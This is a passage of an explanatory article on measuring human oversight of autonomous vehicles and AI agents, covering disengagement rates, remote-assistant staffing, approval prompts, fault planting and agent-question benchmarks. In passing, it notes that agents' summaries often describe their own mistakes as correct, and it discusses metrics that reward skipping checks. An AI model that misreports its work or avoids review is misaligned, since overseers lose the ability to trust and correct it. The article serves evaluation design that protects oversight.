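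A more worrying criticism is that the reports discouraged safety drivers from taking over. They certainly made it possible for a company to improve its score this way. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) examined California's reports for 2022 and 2023 and found that human drivers had started 86% of disengagements on average, some of them "out of an abundance of caution". Suppose a company's cars disengage 100 times in a million miles, and 40 of those are cautious drivers taking over just in case. If the company persuades its drivers to wait longer and those 40 takeovers no longer happen, its average rises from 10,000 miles per disengagement to nearly 17,000 with the same software. If one in 20 of those takeovers would have prevented a crash, the change also leads to two more crashes.

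There is no good evidence that any company did this. Smith's examples are about where companies test, not what they tell their drivers. A company could also have improved its rate more easily by letting its drivers take over whenever they liked and then deciding that safety hadn't required it. That would have made the reports less accurate without making the cars more dangerous. The incentive to take over less often is clear, but its effect on safety drivers is still an inference.

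The descriptions of individual disengagements were often more useful than the rate. According to The Drive, Waymo admitted in its 2017 report that one of its cars had missed a sign forbidding right turns on red. Cruise reported that one car had planned to turn into a lane without enough space and another had failed to yield. An engineer can learn from each of these, but the rate counts them the same as a nervous driver touching the brake.

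### What California measures now

In February 2026, the California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reporting with measures that give a more precise picture of safety. It adopted its updated rules in April and is phasing some of them in, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now report system failures, stuck vehicles, hard braking, crashes and miles travelled, and police can issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. *SB 1246* (2026), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, confirms that the DMV doesn't require companies to report how often a person had to take manual control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a separate bill in 2024 that would have required companies to report disengagements.

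Most of the new measures record what the car does instead of what the person does. One is hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A safety driver can prevent this by taking over early and slowing down gently, so her caution now improves the company's figures. But her takeover could hide a weakness in the software, which is one reason to also record system failures during testing.

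The DMV also decides in stages when a company may remove the driver. For cars, a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial service. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. The DMV's list of highlights doesn't include a low disengagement rate.

The agency can restrict a fleet's size, routes or speed when it sees a danger. In November 2026, it banned Waymo's cars from state freeways after several incidents and called them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Smith had expected companies to collect easy miles on freeways.

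### How many cars per remote assistant?

Commercial robotaxis have no safety driver, but they still use human help. When a car meets a situation it can't handle, a remote assistant can advise it or give it a new goal without steering it. A remote driver can steer, brake and accelerate the car. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey began an investigation into remote assistance. His office argues in a report that companies' reliance on these workers raises questions about how autonomous their cars really are.

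Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars per person, a figure similar to fan-out. If all the cars were running, each could get an average of 84 seconds of attention per hour. But the Assembly's transportation committee points out that nobody outside the company knows how many run at once.

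The number of cars per assistant rises when cars need less help, but also when a company cuts staff and lets cars wait. Knowing how often assistants intervene would help distinguish the two, but none of the seven companies that answered Markey disclosed it. Their response times varied.

An average is also a poor guide to staffing because many cars can need help at once, and a staff that is large enough on an ordinary day can be far too small in an emergency. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco caused Waymo's cars to stop 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. If every stop had needed three minutes of a person's attention, the stops would have taken about 80 hours of work, or more than an hour for each of 70 assistants, though they didn't all happen together and some cars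 may have restarted by themselves.

California state senator Dave Cortese proposed a minimum staffing level for driverless cars in his bill SB 1246. "If you don't have a driver in the car, where is the nearest human?" he asked in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. An early version described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee required one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. By May the bill required one for every five, which would have meant 600 workers for 3,000 cars.

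To support a ratio of about this size, the transportation committee's analysis cites a study by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person can effectively supervise five to seven automated vehicles. Supervisors performed best with five and could handle nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a fault and taking control unnecessarily, much as Crandall and Cummings's operators did with two robots. But the study tested people who watched vehicles continuously. An assistant who waits for a car to request help could look after many more, provided that the cars can detect when they need it.

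The industry's trade association objected to writing any ratio into law and wanted to see first how the DMV's new rules worked. The ratio then seems to have been dropped from the bill. California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) summarises a version amended in June, which required enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents but listed no ratio. Newsom signed the bill in September, and most of it takes effect in July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) lists no ratio among the law's main provisions either. Companies must instead have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, send technicians to vehicles that block traffic, and give the DMV records of their response times every quarter.

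Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. A company can meet that limit by hiring more people or by making its cars need less help, but not by cutting staff and letting callers wait. A fixed ratio would have guaranteed that people were present without showing whether they responded in time, and it would have required the same number of people however reliable the cars became.

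### Should a person approve every action?

One response to low-involvement scores that can reward removing checks is to make the checks compulsory. Anthropic opposes the simplest version, which requires a person to approve every action. In a passage quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, it argues that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent effectively and intervene.

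Anthropic sells agents and benefits from less friction, but its argument against compulsory approval is consistent with Baum and Laux's view that thoughtless approval isn't oversight. The evidence for this argument is limited. Anthropic's study doesn't compare the damage agents do with and without compulsory approval, so it can't show that monitoring is as safe as requiring approval.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, however, argued in 2025 that the risk to people grows with an agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues similarly call autonomy a "double-edged sword", though they leave it to developers to choose a suitable level for each use. A person who hands over more decisions has fewer chances to stop a bad one, even if she missed many of those chances before.

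The two arguments are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions per job, and one action in 10,000 would do serious damage unless somebody stopped it. Over 1,000 jobs, the agent would attempt four dangerous actions on average. If a company asks a person to approve every action, she might read only 30% of so many prompts carefully. If software instead chooses four actions per job for her to approve, it might include 95% of the dangerous ones, and she might read 80% of the prompts carefully because there are fewer.

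| Arrangement | Prompts per job | Dangerous actions stopped | Damaging actions per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 40 | 30% | 2.8 |
| Software chooses what she approves | 4 | 76% | About 1 |
| Nobody approves anything | 0 | 0% | 4 |

With these figures, Anthropic is right that approving every action isn't the safest arrangement. A metric that counts prompts also ranks the selective check above approving everything, but it ranks having no check at all highest. Approving everything would be safer than the selective check if the person still read 90% of all prompts carefully, or if the software missed most of the dangerous actions. The dispute therefore depends on how carefully people read frequent prompts and how often the software lets a dangerous action through, both of which researchers could measure.

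Total harm can rise even if the selective check makes each job safer. With only four prompts per job, the same person may be able to supervise five times as many jobs. When she approved everything, she had time for only 1,000 jobs, with 2.8 damaging actions among them. With selective checks, the rate would fall to about one per 1,000 jobs, but 5,000 jobs would still produce nearly five. Anthropic would then be right about harm per job even though Mitchell and colleagues were right about total harm.

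## How can an evaluation count human effort without penalising oversight?

A developer can save time by approving database commands without reading them. To avoid rewarding this, a team that evaluates agents can decide which checks the job needs before it counts any minutes. For the online shop, the procedure could go like this:

1. *Fix the required oversight.* For example, a person approves every command that changes customer records, and somebody reviews every change before it goes live. A run that skips a check fails, however good the result.
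2. *Log human minutes by kind.* Instructing, answering, approving, monitoring, correcting, repairing and reviewing each get a separate total.
3. *Run three arrangements.* People do the tasks alone, the agent does them alone in a copy of the shop where it can't do harm, and they work together with 10, 20 and 40 minutes of human time per task.
4. *Plant known faults* in the agent's work, and record how many the person catches and how often she raises a false alarm.
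5. *Plot accepted output against human minutes*, with the catch rate beside it.

### Required checks still take time

The minutes spent on required checks belong in the total. If the team left them out, an agent could hand over a tangled change of 2,000 lines, and the hour somebody spent reading it would not be counted. Including them is safe because no agent can improve its score by dropping a check. An agent can still reduce the minutes by explaining its changes clearly or running fewer risky commands, and these are real improvements as long as people still catch as many faults.

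A required check can stop being useful, so the team should set a date to reconsider each one, and reconsider it sooner if the model or the kind of work changes. A trial is usually too small to show whether a review is still worth the effort. Under the rule Lijo uses, a team would need about 3,000 changes without a serious error to show that the rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. Most of the evidence will therefore have to come from records of the review in ordinary use.

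A record of clicks isn't enough to log minutes by kind of activity, because it misses the time people spend thinking. One solution is to have people press a key when they change activity and to check a sample of the resulting logs against screen recordings.

A minute of a person's time can also matter more when other tasks need her help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person helping with several tasks, where an agent that searches for a missing fact itself leaves her free to help with the others. The log should therefore include how many agents she was supervising.

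### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, want machine-learning researchers to make more use of "centaur evaluations", which test people and AI together. They argue that testing AI without people steers developers towards replacing workers instead of helping them.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes the design. The evaluators specify who the people are and what training they get, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. They then treat performance as a function of two resources:

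Y = f(K, L)

The formula is Y = f(K, L), where Y is the team's performance, K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. The person alone scores f(0, L), the AI alone f(K, 0) and the team f(K, L). The slope of f with respect to L is the value of one more human minute. The lab considers these evaluations a good fit for work that needs oversight, but the formula's only output is performance. Anyone who wants to protect oversight would have to add the required checks and the catch rate. The lab is still preparing its own evaluations.

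*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) ran a test of this kind with 45 students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each person attempted four programming problems, two alone and two with GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4, with up to an hour for each problem. Hidden tests decided whether a solution passed.

| Who did the work | Problems solved | 95% confidence interval |
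|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.67% | 0.23% to 1.94% |
| Agent, with help only for procedural failures | 2.89% | 1.70% to 4.88% |
| Person alone | 18.89% | 12.1% to 28.2% |
| Person and agent | 31.11% | 22.5% to 41.3% |

The agent scored near zero because Luo and colleagues kept only types of problem that agents almost always failed. They acknowledge that better agents may solve some of them alone. The comparison between the last two rows is more useful. Average time also fell from about 53 minutes to 47, with every failure counted as a full hour. But the study had a single time limit, so it can't show how ten more minutes would change the results, and nobody recorded which of the agent's errors people caught.

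It also shows why such studies are rare. The 180 attempts took up to about 150 hours of people's time, and the confidence intervals for people with and without the agent still overlap, although a paired test found a significant difference (p = 0.007). Smaller differences need far more data. A team would need roughly 900 tasks with each agent to distinguish reliably between success rates of 80% and 85%. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that these difficulties can be overcome and are no greater than others the field has dealt with. That seems right for large differences, but to detect small ones, a company could compare agents during ordinary work, where it already pays for the human time.

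### Faults planted on purpose

Airports have long tested whether security screeners notice rare dangers. In threat image projection, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it through, a message tells her it was a test. Real threats are too rare to show how well a screener detects them, but the planted images give a detection rate for each person. Authorities generally keep these rates secret, so outsiders can't easily judge how well screeners do.

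An evaluation of agents can use the same idea. An engineer plants faults in the agent's work before the reviewer sees it, for instance by swapping two digits in a tax rate, deleting a test, or widening a command so that it deletes every customer's record instead of one. She plants the same faults in each agent's work and keeps a list of them. Before the work goes live, she removes any that the reviewer missed.

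Planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones. If the engineer changes the code but leaves the agent's summary alone, the two won't match, and a careful reader may notice. When an agent makes a mistake, its summary often describes the mistake as correct. The engineer should change the summary too, and copy errors that agents have made before. She can later compare how often reviewers caught the planted faults with how often they caught the real errors that have since come to light. If they caught 85% of the planted faults but only half of the real ones, the planted ones were too easy.

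A trial with many planted faults will probably overstate the share that reviewers catch in ordinary work, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Planting 40 faults at a rate of one per hundred changes would take 4,000 changes. A large company could do this over several months, but a small team would have to plant faults more densely and treat the catch rate as an upper limit.

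### Two agents with equal output

The numbers in this example are invented. A company tests agents C and D on 100 tasks each at every time limit, and plants 40 faults in each set of tasks. Agent C works quietly and delivers its change with a one-line summary. Agent D pauses at doubtful points and lists what it changed and why.

| Human minutes per task | Accepted tasks, C | Faults caught, C | Accepted tasks, D | Faults caught, D |
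|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 15% | 60 | 60% |
| 20 | 80 | 30% | 80 | 85% |
| 40 | 85 | 40% | 92 | 90% |

At 20 minutes of human time per task, agents C and D both yield 2.4 accepted tasks per human hour. With C, the person spends 4 minutes on instructions, 1 on answers, 5 on approving, monitoring and reviewing, and 10 on repairs. With D, she spends the same 4 minutes on instructions, but 3 on answers, 11 on approving, monitoring and reviewing, and 2 on repairs. The company could advertise either agent as the better one by choosing which of these figures to report.

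| Headline figure at 20 minutes | C | D | What a reader would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no intervention | 60% | 15% | C's repairs after it stops, and the faults people miss |
| Minutes of oversight per task | 5 | 11 | Whether those minutes catch anything |
| Accepted tasks per human hour | 2.4 | 2.4 | The difference in catch rates |
| Planted faults caught | 30% | 85% | How often each agent makes such faults itself |

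Output can be equal in a trial of 100 tasks because the agents may make no serious faults of their own in so few tasks. If each agent makes one such fault in every 200 tasks, it would make about 50 over 10,000 tasks. The reviewer would miss about 35 of C's and seven or eight of D's. If each missed fault took 40 hours to fix, accepted output would fall to about 1.7 tasks per human hour with C and 2.2 with D.

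The catch rate isn't enough by itself either. If C made a serious fault in only one task in 1,000, about seven would get through, no worse than D. With only forty planted faults, the 95% intervals are also wide, roughly 18% to 45% for C and 71% to 93% for D. The trial can distinguish these two agents, but it couldn't distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 85%.

The company can use the other time limits to decide how much attention to give each task. Raising the limit from 20 minutes to 40 minutes per task with D adds 12 accepted tasks per hundred but takes 33 more hours. Suppose a person working alone spends 40 minutes on each task and gets 75 in 100 accepted. In those 33 hours she could get about 37 other tasks accepted, so the extra time with D is worthwhile only if catching a few more faults matters a great deal.

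### Scoring the agent's questions

Some benchmarks score whether an agent asks for help when it needs to, which a count of interruptions can't show. In HiL-Bench, whose tasks have planted gaps in their instructions, Trinh and colleagues combine two figures. Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a gap. The score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

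Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%. An agent that asks nothing gets no credit.

Models have improved quickly on these tasks. Trinh and colleagues reported that the best model on an earlier version of the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7, solved about 28% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at about 80% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%, apparently on the same measure. These scores don't show how many needless questions the models asked. Agents in this benchmark are told that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when stuck, which may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra does well here but seldom asks in PersonaCUABench.

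Other benchmarks try to identify questions that waste the user's time. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, distinguishes between details the agent could infer from the user's history and details only the user can supply. By default, the best agent asked about only 44.3% of the latter. Pu and colleagues flag questions that repeat earlier ones, questions that the instructions already answer, and sets of three or more questions that improve the result too little to justify their number.

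These scores can penalise oversight. If an agent in HiL-Bench asked "May I delete these records?", the simulated human would call the question irrelevant unless it concerned a planted gap, and the agent's precision would fall. When Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions, they deducted 0.1 points for each irrelevant one. An evaluation should therefore exclude required approvals from any score for questions. Ask-F1 also weights precision and recall equally, although a needless question may take one minute to answer and failing to ask a necessary one may lead to forty minutes of repair.

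### Can software play the user?

Most of these benchmarks use a language model as the user because people are slow and expensive. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this substitution by having 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, and in up to 77.8% when a model played the customer.

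The simulated customers were too helpful. They gave more information at the start than people did, were more polite, and objected less when the agent went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues wrote new instructions for one simulator based on their findings, some of its behaviour became more human but its overall realism score fell.

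The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The paper also compared simulated customers with real people in four countries, on a smaller set of tasks, and found that simulation made some tasks look too easy and others too hard. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 31% of the American participants. Part of that gap is probably chance, since Seshadri and colleagues had picked those tasks for their bad results.

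The success rate was also higher for speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), and the simulation was less accurate for the second group. A team should therefore recruit participants who resemble its actual users.

A simulated user can also give wrong answers. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated user's answers contradicted the task. Runs with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others, so a bad result after a question isn't always the agent's fault.

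Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and both easy and hard cases. The evaluators should report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators. This would make the trial of C and D cheaper, since a simulator could answer most of their questions while the company tunes its instructions. But people should do the reviewing when the company measures catch rates, because the planted faults are partly there to detect boredom, and a language model doesn't get bored after the fortieth approval.

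Zhou and colleagues also found that customers often disagreed with the benchmark's software about whether a conversation had succeeded. Customers judged 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Either side can be wrong. For example, a customer may be pleased with a refund that the shop's rules forbid. Evaluators therefore need to say who accepts the work and by what rule.

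### When a plain count is enough

Neglect time is the right measure when nobody can reach the agent. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. Suppose the delay is 15 minutes each way and an operator needs 5 minutes to decide what a stuck rover should do. Each request for help then stops the rover for 35 minutes. If the rover needs help after every 10 minutes of work, it works 22% of the time. If it needs help after every eight hours of work, it works 93% of the time. Adding staff on Earth cannot make up for a short neglect time. People have to check the plan before each stretch of work and read the results afterwards, and the rover must be able to stop safely by itself.

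Counting interventions also helps developers find faults in a single agent. If interventions double after an update while the tasks, the supervisors and their instructions about when to step in stay the same, the developers know to examine the update. Fan-out is still useful for staffing when robots do separate jobs and people can easily see when one has failed.

Anyone who reports such a number should say exactly what it measures. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, reviewed the field and found no agreed set of measures. Researchers had used "neglect tolerance" to mean a fall in performance below expectations, the time needed to catch up, the time a machine sits idle, or the time it runs without a user. A rover that stands still for an hour would do badly on the fall in performance but could do well on the time it runs without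 a user.
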